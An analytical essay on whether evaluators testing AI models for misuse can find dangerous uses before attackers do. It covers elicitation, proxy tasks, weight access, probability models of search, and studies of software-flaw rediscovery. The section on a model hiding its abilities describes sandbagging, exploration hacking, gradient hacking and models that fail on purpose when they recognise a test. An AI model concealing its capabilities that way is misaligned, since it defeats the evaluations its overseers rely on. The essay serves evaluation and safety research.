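# Evaluator advantage in testing AI for dangerous misuse: can evaluators outpace attackers who have the same models?

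## What a misuse evaluation is and what it can show

A misuse evaluation tests whether people could use a given AI model to cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The leading AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and some governments run their own. In Britain, they are run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. The results matter because a developer that finds no dangerous capability may treat the model as safe to release without special precautions.

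Suppose a developer's team spends several weeks testing whether a new model can help with attacks on corporate networks. The model fails every task, and the company releases it. The team has learned only that this model did not succeed at these tasks when these people tried to make it succeed. The company has acted on a much broader claim, that nobody outside will get serious help from the model in attacking a network. The test supports that claim only with further assumptions.

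### The four steps

According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, evaluators usually name the threat vectors, design proxy tasks, try to get the model to do those tasks, and act if it can.

A threat vector is a specific route by which an attacker could use the model to cause harm, so "hacking" is too vague to count as one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer might argue that a model adds no unacceptable cyber risk, and defines each threat vector by an actor, a method and a target. In its worked example, a person with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as someone one grade more skilled could. The uplift is the gain over what that person could do without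 the model. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to examine at least the easiest vectors, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This advice covers only familiar kinds of attack. For novel ones, which nobody can list beforehand, they rely on monitoring after release.

Next, evaluators need proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous one, because they can't test a model by having it attack a working power company. A common proxy is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Scoring is automatic because it only requires checking whether the solver has the string. Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attack combines dozens of steps, so AISI built a longer exercise called "The Last Ones". It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate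 network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as extracting sensitive data from a protected internal database by using stolen credentials and moving from machine to machine. The steps are grouped into nine milestones so that evaluators can score partial progress.

The meaning of a result depends on the choice of proxy task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure at the proxy is reassuring only if any model that could carry out the real attack could also do the proxy. Success is alarming only if any model that can do the proxy could also carry out the attack. One task rarely meets both conditions. When the proxy is easier than a real attack, failure is informative but success is ambiguous, and the reverse is true of a harder one. AISI's simulated networks are somewhat easier than real targets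 because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The third step, getting the model to do the tasks, is called elicitation. Evaluators try to bring out the model's best performance by giving it better instructions, tools such as a command line with standard hacking software, and scaffolding, which is a program around the model that lets it act, see the result and act again. They may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task, or give it more computation. The same model can score very differently depending on these choices. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about what a model can do that leaves them out is really a claim about a testing configuration. Some evaluators instead give the model to volunteers and measure how much better they do with it than without it. Goemans and colleagues value these uplift studies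 but call them expensive, and they doubt that participants are as determined as real attackers.

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, which is one obstacle to elicitation because a model that refuses to attack a network gets the same score as one that does not know how. To measure ability, evaluators therefore use a helpful-only model, a version without the training to refuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for testing and handling dangerous capabilities, calls for a version that has a negligible rate of refusals and the best available scaffolding. If the team in the example skipped this precaution, its blank result may mean only that the model refused.

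The last step is to act on the results, for example, Barnett and Thiergart suggest, by holding back the release or stopping further training until the developer has resolved the risk. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group compares the scores with levels fixed in advance. If the scores fall below those levels, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. This conclusion assumes that if the evaluators could not make the model perform, it probably has no dangerous capability and is safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and defend that assumption.

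### Why a success proves more than a failure

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to finish The Last Ones. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The three completions show that the model can do it, even though the other seven attempts fell short. Whatever testers later discover, the model's ability is at least that great. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call this a lower bound in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*.

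A failed attempt does not show that a model is incapable of a task. At that success rate of three in ten, a team with the budget for a single attempt would have recorded a failure seven times out of ten. AISI also let the models run to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so a team that could afford fewer tokens would have measured weaker performance.

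A successful result proves only the capability that the task measured. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The gap between the measured task and actual misuse can be wider in other fields. In biology, writing a protocol for recovering a virus is a real capability, but it doesn't show that someone could carry the protocol out. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect on completing the whole sequence of laboratory work.

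Failures are harder to interpret because they have many possible causes. The model may lack the ability, or it may have had poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little computation. It may also have failed at a part of the task that has little to do with the danger being tested. For example, Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so AISI would not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (the same model after more training) had solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. This does not prove that the April test missed anything, since the model had changed in between, but it does show that the April result was out of date within weeks.

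More effort narrows the gap between what evaluators get a model to do and what it can do, but never quite closes it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out a model's best performance, so a model that fails a test may always pass it after further training or with a new scaffold. OpenAI's policy likewise treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

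It would be a mistake to conclude that a failure counts for nothing. How much it counts depends on how likely the evaluators were to miss the capability if it was there. Write *p* for the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and *m* for the chance that this team would miss it. If a model without the capability always fails, then after a failure the probability that the capability is there all the same is

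*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose, for illustration, that two teams each start with a 20 per cent probability that a model has a dangerous capability, and the model fails both teams' tests. The first team's test misses the capability one time in ten when it is present, so the failure lowers the probability to about 2 per cent. The second team's test misses it eight times in ten, so the probability falls only to about 17 per cent and the team has learned very little. Both teams would report the same result, because the score doesn't include the miss rate.

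Most real evaluations find a mixture of successes and failures. Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI to test its model GPT-6 Astra, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest class, "Elite". The 86 solutions show that Astra can solve those challenges, but the failures in the Elite class show only that Irregular didn't get Astra to solve any, and don't establish whether someone else could.

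For misuse, at least, evaluators need to know what people could get a model to do, which is easier than knowing everything it could ever do. To find this out, they have to be better at searching than the people they are worried about.

### Capability and safeguards

A "safety test" may address whether a model is capable of a harm, or whether anyone who wants to do that harm can get the model to help. The safeguards between the capability and the user are refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account bans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, assigns a different test to each question. Capability evaluations establish whether safeguards are necessary, and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers against the finished system, establishes whether they are sufficient.

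GPT-6 Astra shows that a developer can judge a model capable of serious harm and still release it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's framework. According to OpenAI, Astra, if suitably equipped and connected, can find previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems, with no human directing it from one stage to the next. OpenAI released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) bases the case for release on strengthened protections, not on any claim that the model could not do the harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these protections include training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity.

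The evidence for such a release is also of a different kind. According to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited requests in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. These tests measure how often the models refuse, and the 86 solved challenges measure hacking ability, so neither result can be inferred from the other. The 91.5 per cent is also not the share of attacks prevented, because a user who is refused can ask again, and monitoring may catch a user who gets an answer.

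Red teaming that finds nothing has the same weakness as capability testing that finds nothing. Shah and colleagues call it naive to argue that outsiders will not cause real harm because the developer's own testers cannot cause even simulated harm with the protected model. Since an outsider may put in far more effort, they compensate by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

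How much the safeguards matter depends on who holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Under closed access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send in requests, so the developer can screen each request, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. It can also choose its customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to only a small group of vetted customers.

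An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A user can run it on their own machine without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can train it further to alter even its refusal training. The developer cannot take the model back. As Goemans and colleagues note, people can copy and redistribute it, so a safety argument for such a model needs more foresight at the start. Testing has to account for these differences. OpenAI's framework calls for evaluators to fine-tune a model if its weights are to be made public, and it lists the release of weights as a change that can make an earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer applicable.

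## The condition: evaluators must find what attackers would find

Evaluators who test a model for misuse are standing in for the people who might misuse it. If the evaluators fail, the developer wants to conclude that those people would fail too. In their December 2024 paper on what evaluations can and cannot do, Barnett and Thiergart explain when this conclusion would follow. They do not number their premises, but there are four:

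1. If evaluators cannot use a model to cause harm through any threat vector, the developer may assume that the model does not increase the risk of misuse.
2. This assumption is sound only if the evaluators are better than attackers at finding and exploiting dangerous uses.
3. To be better, evaluators may need models and tools that attackers do not have.
4. If a developer publishes the weights, or someone leaks them, attackers are on essentially the same footing as the evaluators.

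Once attackers have the weights, evaluators may no longer be better at finding dangerous uses, so their failure to find one no longer shows that the model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluators could in principle find what attackers would find, but were not doing so in practice. They considered it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time were overlooking important threat vectors or failing to bring out the models' full capabilities.

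Evaluators may need more access to a model than attackers have, but they could also do better because they have more people, expertise or money. If the developer loses control of the weights, evaluators lose the advantage that comes from access. Whether they keep any advantage depends on what other resources they have.

"Better" also needs a more exact meaning. Attackers would find some set *A* of dangerous uses in a model, and evaluators find some set *E*. If *E* is empty, the developer needs *A* to be empty too, so evaluators must find at least one dangerous use whenever attackers would find any. It need not be one that attackers would find, because a single discovery is enough to stop the release.

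A developer that fixes whatever the evaluators found and then releases the model needs a stricter condition, *A* ⊆ *E*, which means that the evaluators found everything attackers would find. Barnett and Thiergart set this stricter standard, requiring evaluators to identify, and reliably deal with, every threat vector that attackers could exploit.

A team of evaluators can be better than the attackers by any ordinary measure and still miss a dangerous use that the attackers find. Suppose the evaluators find 50 dangerous uses, the developer blocks all 50, and attackers find only three. If one of those three is not among the 50, the attackers can still misuse the model. A team no better than the attackers might find the same three, but the developer would be relying on luck.

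### Three ways to miss a dangerous use

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart) names three assumptions behind the claim that an existing model lacks dangerous capabilities: the evaluators have considered every relevant threat vector, a model must be able to do the proxy task to do the harm, and the elicitation was adequate. If any of these is false, the evaluators can miss a danger even if they did the rest of the work well.

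Evaluators may overlook a threat vector that attackers would use. Suppose a team tests a model and correctly concludes that it can't find flaws in a company's software. An attacker could instead have the model phone the company's help desk, imitate an employee and talk someone into resetting a password, which the team never tested. Goemans and colleagues point out that some methods of attack are secret for reasons of national security, so they advise developers to work with national cybersecurity authorities. Barnett and Thiergart also imagine biological threats that no human expert would have listed but that a language model might spot if it had also learned from genomic data.

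The assumption about proxy tasks fails when there is another path to the same harm. Suppose evaluators decide that a model would have to write an attack program from scratch to break into an outdated server. They use that as the proxy task, and the model fails. An attacker then gives the model a published program for attacking a similar server and asks the model to adapt it, which is much easier. The evaluators had listed this threat vector, but they tested a skill the attacker didn't need.

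NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the American standards agency, recommends proxy tasks that are at least as easy as the real harm. This would have helped with the server, but a model that fails an easier task may still be able to do the harm, because models sometimes fail at things that people find easy and succeed at things that people find hard. Goemans and colleagues also worry that a team under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly.

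Barnett and Thiergart recount a well-known case of inadequate elicitation. CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests from 2024, included buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data past the end of the memory reserved for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, exploited 5 per cent of them. Google's Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and 100 per cent when it could try several times. Relying on the original score would have meant underestimating an attacker with the better scaffold by a factor of at least 14. The gap is not always so large, but the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would.

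Barnett and Thiergart suggest a different remedy for each assumption. To cover the threat vectors, they want evaluators to work with threat assessors and experts in the field. To choose valid proxies, evaluators need to understand the attack as well as the attackers do. They call for unequal affordances (kinds of access that one side has and the other lacks) only for elicitation, which limits how much their premise about unequal access can support. For example, evaluators might have a helpful-only model and the right to fine-tune it, while the public has only a monitored connection to the finished product.

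Evaluators can more easily discover whether a model can do a task if they have a helpful-only version, but they still have to work out which tasks to test. A developer could therefore guard its weights perfectly and still release a dangerous model because nobody thought to test for the danger. Barnett and Thiergart recommend stopping development of high-risk systems unless all three assumptions very probably hold.

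### Standing in for people and standing in for models

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a January 2025 Redwood Research essay by Joshua Clymer, distinguishes two questions about a model that evaluators can answer with the same techniques. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on how dangerous a model could become when used by a human adversary, who might prompt it, build a scaffold around it or fine-tune it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on how dangerously the model might behave in real use, where inputs could bring out behaviour that the tests did not.

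In both kinds of elicitation, evaluators replace the person or the model with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. The stand-in for a person is a red team, and the stand-in for a model is a version that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly might, such as one that no longer holds back during tests. Many evaluations need both kinds, but misuse evaluations mainly need human-bounding elicitation.

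Clymer's criterion for human-bounding elicitation requires the red team to be more capable than the people it stands in for. His example is 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the people who would attempt an attack alone, and each contractor is probably more skilled. Because the criterion compares labour and skill, a developer can document the comparison and an outsider can check it.

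The criterion is simple only while the model and its surroundings stay the same. New scaffolds and training methods can make an old model more dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also lists new agent frameworks and new ways of getting around safeguards among the outside developments that can change what users get from a released model. Clymer doubts that any developer could assemble a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community, but he argues that the contractors can keep up with the terrorists by reading the same publications. That works only if the developer keeps repeating the tests. Repeating them is of little use unless the developer can act on a bad result, so Clymer's remedy depends on the software staying secure on the developer's servers.

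Even if nothing changes, a team's size and skill are only indirect evidence that it would find what attackers would find. A hundred contractors with similar training may all overlook a route that one terrorist with an unusual job might know.

### Why misuse sets a lower bar

Attackers cannot use an ability that nobody can draw out of a model, so evaluators concerned only with misuse can ignore it. For this reason, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could in principle assess misuse. They know of no way to justify the same confidence about a model that acts on its own against its developer's intentions.

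With such a model, evaluators have no human standard to measure themselves against. They would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, because the model might use abilities that no human has discovered. It might find threat vectors that people have overlooked, or reach its goal by a method so unlike a human's that it never needs the skill that the proxy task tests. It might also fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

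The danger also arises at a different time. A developer can finish training a model, test it for misuse and decide not to release it, as long as nobody steals it in the meantime. A model with harmful aims of its own could do damage during training or internal use, so a test before release could come too late.

The contrast is less sharp when an attacker hands the whole job to the model. Goemans and colleagues note that a technically skilled attacker could build an agent from a model, and that the agent might be more capable than the attacker using the model directly. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues, raises the possibility that a model will devise harmful strategies that the red team has not considered, and suggests testing the model's ability to plan.

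According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can run attacks unaided, which makes this a practical concern. An attacker with such a model doesn't have to think of the attack route. Evaluators can give the same agent the same goal and let it search, and they may find the same routes. Whether they find what attackers would find then depends less on human ingenuity and more on how many attempts each side can pay for and how closely the test resembles the real target.

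### A model that hides what it can do

A model that conceals a dangerous ability from evaluators defeats a misuse evaluation only if it reveals that ability to attackers.

In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger sets out what evaluators must assume to trust each kind of test. If they give the model tasks without training it on them, they must assume that it is not gaming the evaluation. A model that detects it is being tested can give any answer without being penalized for a wrong one.

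Evaluators can make concealment harder by fine-tuning the model on the task with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A model that fails on purpose gets less reward, so training should remove the habit. But training can reward only what the model tries, so it doesn't work if the model never takes the successful action. Hubinger calls this behavior exploration hacking. Evaluators can counter it by adding human demonstrations of the task. However, people can't demonstrate tasks that they can judge but not do, and those tasks are the main reason to use reinforcement learning.

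Where demonstrations of a task exist, evaluators can train the model on those alone. They split the demonstrations at random into a training set and a test set, fine-tune the model on the first, and test it on the second. Because the model doesn't choose what to explore in this kind of training, it could keep hiding its ability only by influencing how training changes it, which is called gradient hacking. Hubinger expects this to be so difficult that these tests should remain reliable until models are well beyond human ability, unless the developer lets a model edit its own weights or do something similar.

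Clymer is more worried about ordinary failures. There may be too few demonstrations, or the model may do the task better in its own way than by copying a human. He calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

For misuse, a model that hides an ability from everyone is not a serious problem. Evaluators can't elicit the ability, but neither can attackers, so evaluators are right to conclude that people cannot misuse it. Goemans and colleagues therefore treat sandbagging as less relevant to a safety argument that is strictly about misuse. Whether the model is dangerous when it acts on its own is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

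The serious case is a model that hides its ability only when it recognises a test. An attacker with a real target would then see more of the model's ability than the evaluators did, despite having less access. Hubinger thinks a model could become better at recognising tests than evaluators are at disguising them, because it could assume it was in a test until it saw something no tester could fake. In an example he borrows from the researcher Paul Christiano, the model waits until it sees the factors of a particular, extremely large number that nobody knows how to factor. An ordinary attacker could not supply those factors either, so a model that cautious would be useless to the attacker too. A model that accepted a real company's network as proof would be much more dangerous. Fine-tuning on demonstrations is the evaluators' best protection here because it doesn't require them to fool the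 model.

### Attackers with the resources of a state

Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outdo amateurs but not necessarily states, which can employ many specialists and may have better data. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state that fine-tunes a model on a private database of software vulnerabilities, which might bring out hacking abilities that evaluators with only public examples would miss. States' full capabilities are classified, so evaluators also have little way of knowing how far behind they are. They might therefore be unable to tell whether they meet the condition for harms that only a state could carry out.

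Missing a capability adds little risk if the capability gives attackers little uplift over what they can already do. A state that already employs enough specialists to break into a power grid, for example, may gain little by eliciting the same skill from a model. Barnett and Thiergart accept this for models that do not greatly exceed human ability. But they say a state would invest heavily in elicitation if the model offered something new or saved enough money, and that even a model below human level could make unprecedented attacks possible through automation. Given GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating, this partial reassurance seems weaker now than it was in 2024.

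Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the alarm threshold low enough that a model below it would still not be dangerous if a state got somewhat better performance from it than the evaluators did. A developer could also leave states out of its safety claim, which is reasonable if the developer says so.

### A danger that evaluators find but cannot remove

Barnett and Thiergart require evaluators to deal reliably with threat vectors as well as identify them. If a team discovers that a model can take control of a common type of industrial machine through a flaw in hardware that the owners cannot update, being better than attackers at searching will not help the team deal with the threat.

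The developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable of the harm. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), once a system has crossed a dangerous threshold, its developer must argue instead that people will not use the capability to cause unacceptable harm. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, that argument can rest on safeguards. If these are not enough, NIST advises the developer to consider changes such as limiting the release to fewer users or delaying it. The developer of an open-weight model has to make that decision before publishing the weights. Keeping the model from attackers would not repair the machines, and their owners would still need time to replace them.

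Barnett and Thiergart expect a developer at this point to have strong economic and political incentives to adopt a quick, incomplete fix, or to argue that the science of evaluation is too young to justify stopping. So they want developers to commit to conservative limits in advance, in a form that trusted outsiders can verify.

### Does the condition ask too much?

No team can be certain that it has thought of every way to misuse a general-purpose model, because it cannot count the ones it missed. *Safety Cases* states that "red teams will inevitably miss threat vectors." If the condition requires evaluators to find every threat vector, all evaluations fail it, and it cannot be used to distinguish careful evaluations from careless ones.

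*Declare and Justify* sets a slightly easier condition. Barnett and Thiergart ask evaluators to be correctly confident that they can find all the threat vectors that malicious actors would be able to find. This excludes threat vectors that no human attacker could find, but the malicious actors still include states, so the condition is still very hard to meet.

A weaker version of the condition requires evaluators to match only particular attackers. *Safety Cases* asks developers to identify who the malicious actors might be, along with their resources and motivation, and then to argue that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with them. Since the red team will probably not discover the best scaffold for each task, the developer also needs a margin of safety. It can measure this by testing the model on a series of easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model manages only the easiest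 ones, it is far from able to do the real task, and a somewhat better scaffold is unlikely to change that. Alternatively, the developer can watch for better scaffolds and withdraw the model if necessary, which requires secure weights.

Official guidance follows the weaker version. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, commits its signatories to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to each risk. Under the NIST draft, developers should compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker. If the red team has less than the attacker, the developer can compensate by giving it more access to the model or by splitting complex tasks into parts. Goemans and colleagues also adjust the effort to the attacker, suggesting that limited elicitation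 may be enough for unsophisticated attackers but that sophisticated ones require the best available methods.

An evaluator that only matches an attacker may still miss what the attacker finds, because two equally capable teams can search the same model and find different things. A developer that has matched each attacker separately also hasn't matched all of them together, and only one needs to succeed. Clymer's contractor example avoids this problem because he compares the contractors with the combined pool of terrorists. The European code partly makes up for its modest wording by requiring state-of-the-art elicitation and giving evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

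Evaluators can need a large team just to match the labour of one group of attackers. The code's glossary, in describing threats to an organisation's security, includes a group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. If a group of that size spent three months, or about 60 working days each, trying to misuse a model, it would put in about 600 days of labour. The code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, and matching that labour in 20 days would take a team of 30. A smaller team might do as well if its access to the model saved it enough work, but the developer would have to show that the access saved that much.

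Evaluators can hope to meet only the weaker condition, which supports a weaker conclusion. A developer that has tested a model against lone amateurs may conclude that they are unlikely to get serious help from it, but not that the model adds no misuse risk. The specified attackers can also become more capable after the test, which is partly why NIST suggests a margin of safety.

To check such a claim, an outsider needs to know which attackers the developer had in mind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the European code's requirement with what eight developers report about their tests. It lists, for example, flexible token limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These details help show how hard the evaluators tried, but not whether an attacker would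 have tried harder.

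## The odds that evaluators find the attacker's route first

A developer might report that its evaluators spent 3,000 hours trying to misuse a model. How reassuring this is depends on how long dangerous uses take to find and how long attackers will search. Modeling evaluators and attackers as searchers gives a rough way to quantify this.

Suppose that a particular route to harm takes *M* hours to find on average, and that every hour of searching has the same chance, 1/*M*, of turning it up. If *M* is 1,000, the chance of getting through one hour without finding the route is 0.999. The chance of getting through two hours is 0.999 × 0.999, and the chance of getting through *H* hours is 0.999 multiplied by itself *H* times. For any large *M*, the result is very close to exp(−*H*/*M*), where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The chance that the evaluators have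 found the route by then is the rest:

1 − exp(−*H*/*M*).

The chance that evaluators have found a given route is only 63 per cent after *M* hours, the average search time, because some very long searches raise the average. After three times *M* it is 95 per cent, which leaves a miss rate of 5 per cent for that route.

Assuming a constant chance per hour of finding the route is crude, since searchers learn and also run out of ideas, but evidence from software gives the assumption some support. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study of secret software flaws, Ablon and Bogart (2017) tried three standard curves for how long a flaw survives before outsiders discover it. All three fitted reasonably well, and Ablon and Bogart chose the exponential curve because the risk of discovery seemed roughly constant over a flaw's life.

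### Paddy and Brian

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used the same reasoning in his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* to argue that attackers have a large built-in advantage. In his example, Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer. Brian works for the army and has to find Paddy's way in before Paddy does. The software has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

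Of the million bugs, Paddy, the attacker, finds about one a year, while Brian, the defender, finds about 10,000. But the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is about 1 per cent (1 − exp(−10,000,000/1,000,000,000)).

Anderson gives different results, in which Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10 per cent chance that Paddy's is among them. Both figures are ten times too high for his inputs, and would be about right if Brian had 100 million hours a year. The mistake overstates Brian's chances. Anderson says that Brian will find the bug after ten years, but on the stated inputs his chance of having found it by then would be only about 10 per cent.

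Brian searches 10,000 times as much as Paddy but still almost certainly misses the bug Paddy finds. His chance of finding it depends on how many hours he searches relative to the bug's difficulty, not on his lead over Paddy. It also doesn't help him much if most bugs are harmless. Anderson supposes that only 1 per cent are critical to security. Paddy then needs 100 volunteers, or a grey market where he can trade discoveries with other groups, but Brian's chance of having found any given critical bug is still 1 per cent.

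### Twenty routes to harm

Evaluators of AI models would have better odds than Brian if the dangerous uses were fewer and easier to find. In an invented example, a model has 20 routes to harm, each takes 1,000 hours to find on average, and evaluators search for 3,000 hours. That is about 19 people working for the 20 business days that the European code gives as appropriate for most evaluations. As in Anderson's example, any hour of searching could turn up any of the routes.

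The evaluators have a 95 per cent chance of finding any given route, so their chance of finding all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. On average, they miss one route.

Now suppose attackers search the same model independently for 1,000 hours. They have a 63 per cent chance of finding a given route, so the chance that they find it and the evaluators miss it is 0.63 × 0.05, or about 3 per cent. Over 20 routes, the probability that the attackers find at least one route the evaluators missed is about 47 per cent. If the attackers have 10,000 hours between them, they find nearly every route, and the probability rises to about 64 per cent. More hours would not raise it further, because in the other 36 per cent of cases the evaluators missed nothing.

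A developer faces the 47 or 64 per cent risk only if it blocks the known routes and then releases the model. If finding one route is enough to stop the release, these evaluators are almost certain to find one, because with 20 routes available the first takes them only 50 hours on average.

In this example, the evaluators' chance of finding all 20 routes rises from 36 to 95 per cent if they have 6,000 hours, and falls to about one in 10,000 if they have 1,000. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days with a new model instead of weeks, often through a single connection that they shared with other testers and that capped their use.

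The gain from doubling the hours also depends on the routes being equally hard to find. Suppose there is a twenty-first route that takes 10,000 hours to find on average. Evaluators with 6,000 hours would miss it 55 per cent of the time, and attackers with 10,000 hours would find it 63 per cent of the time, so there is a 35 per cent chance that only the attackers find it. That is about seven times the risk from the other 20 routes combined.

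Large programs seem to contain many flaws of this kind. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla (2005) cites an argument by Robert Brady, Anderson and a colleague that testing a large system quickly brings diminishing returns once testers have removed the most obvious bugs. Evaluators who have stopped finding new routes therefore can't tell from their test results whether they have found them all or have only the hard ones left.

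### How often two searchers find the same thing

These calculations treat the two searches as independent, meaning that attackers are no more likely to find a route if evaluators have found it. The actual overlap could be larger, because routes that are easy for one side to find are usually easy for the other, or smaller, because the two sides look in different places. Two studies from 2017 measured the overlap for software flaws, partly to inform governments that keep flaws secret for spying and need to know how soon somebody else will find them.

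Ablon and Bogart obtained data on 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). A private research group had collected them between 2002 and 2016, mostly by finding the flaws itself. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of the flaws outsiders later found and disclosed. Outsiders found 0.87 per cent of the group's stock in the median 90-day period, 5.76 per cent in the median year, and about 40 per cent over the whole 14 years.

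The yearly figure may understate rediscovery. Using a subset of 127 exploits, the same study estimates that a flaw survives for an average of 6.9 years before outsiders disclose it. If the risk is constant, that implies a rediscovery rate of about 13 per cent a year. This rate is higher partly because the subset leaves out flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, and others whose status was uncertain. Neither figure includes flaws that outsiders found but kept secret, as an intelligence agency might.

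Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked for duplicates in bug reports instead. They collected records of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it. Overall, 12.7 per cent had been rediscovered. The rate was 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser, 14.0 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for the Android operating system. It was 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but that figure comes from only two duplicates among 57 flaws. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

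Herr and colleagues think their method probably undercounts duplicate discoveries, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public and some projects keep poor records. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. However, some of the duplicates may not be independent discoveries, since bug hunters follow one another's work to see where to look. The count also includes flaws that both an outsider and Google's automated testing system found, possibly with the same tool. Herr and colleagues defend including these because attackers can use widely available tools too.

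The most dangerous flaws may be the least likely to be found twice. Bugcrowd, a company that connects software firms with bug hunters, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9 per cent of its most severe flaws were rediscoveries, compared with 28.1 per cent of those in the next tier down.

The two studies also compare different kinds of searchers. Herr and colleagues looked at people who all report what they find to the software's maker. Ablon and Bogart compared the public with a private group whose stock of flaws they thought resembled a sophisticated state's. They suggest the overlap between the two was small because private groups look for different flaws and use different techniques. Evaluators should therefore probably expect less overlap with a state than with attackers who rely on public tools.

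Neither study measured dangerous uses of AI models, but their results help check the invented example. In the search model, a rediscovery rate of 12.7 per cent means that all the other searchers together spent only about 14 per cent of the average time it takes to find such a flaw. The evaluators in the example spend three times that average, or about 22 times as much as the other searchers combined. Real evaluators may spend far less.

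### When both sides search with the same model

Ablon and Bogart noted that researchers using the same techniques could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. By 2026 many bug hunters were using the same few language models, and the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, were seeing many more duplicate reports.

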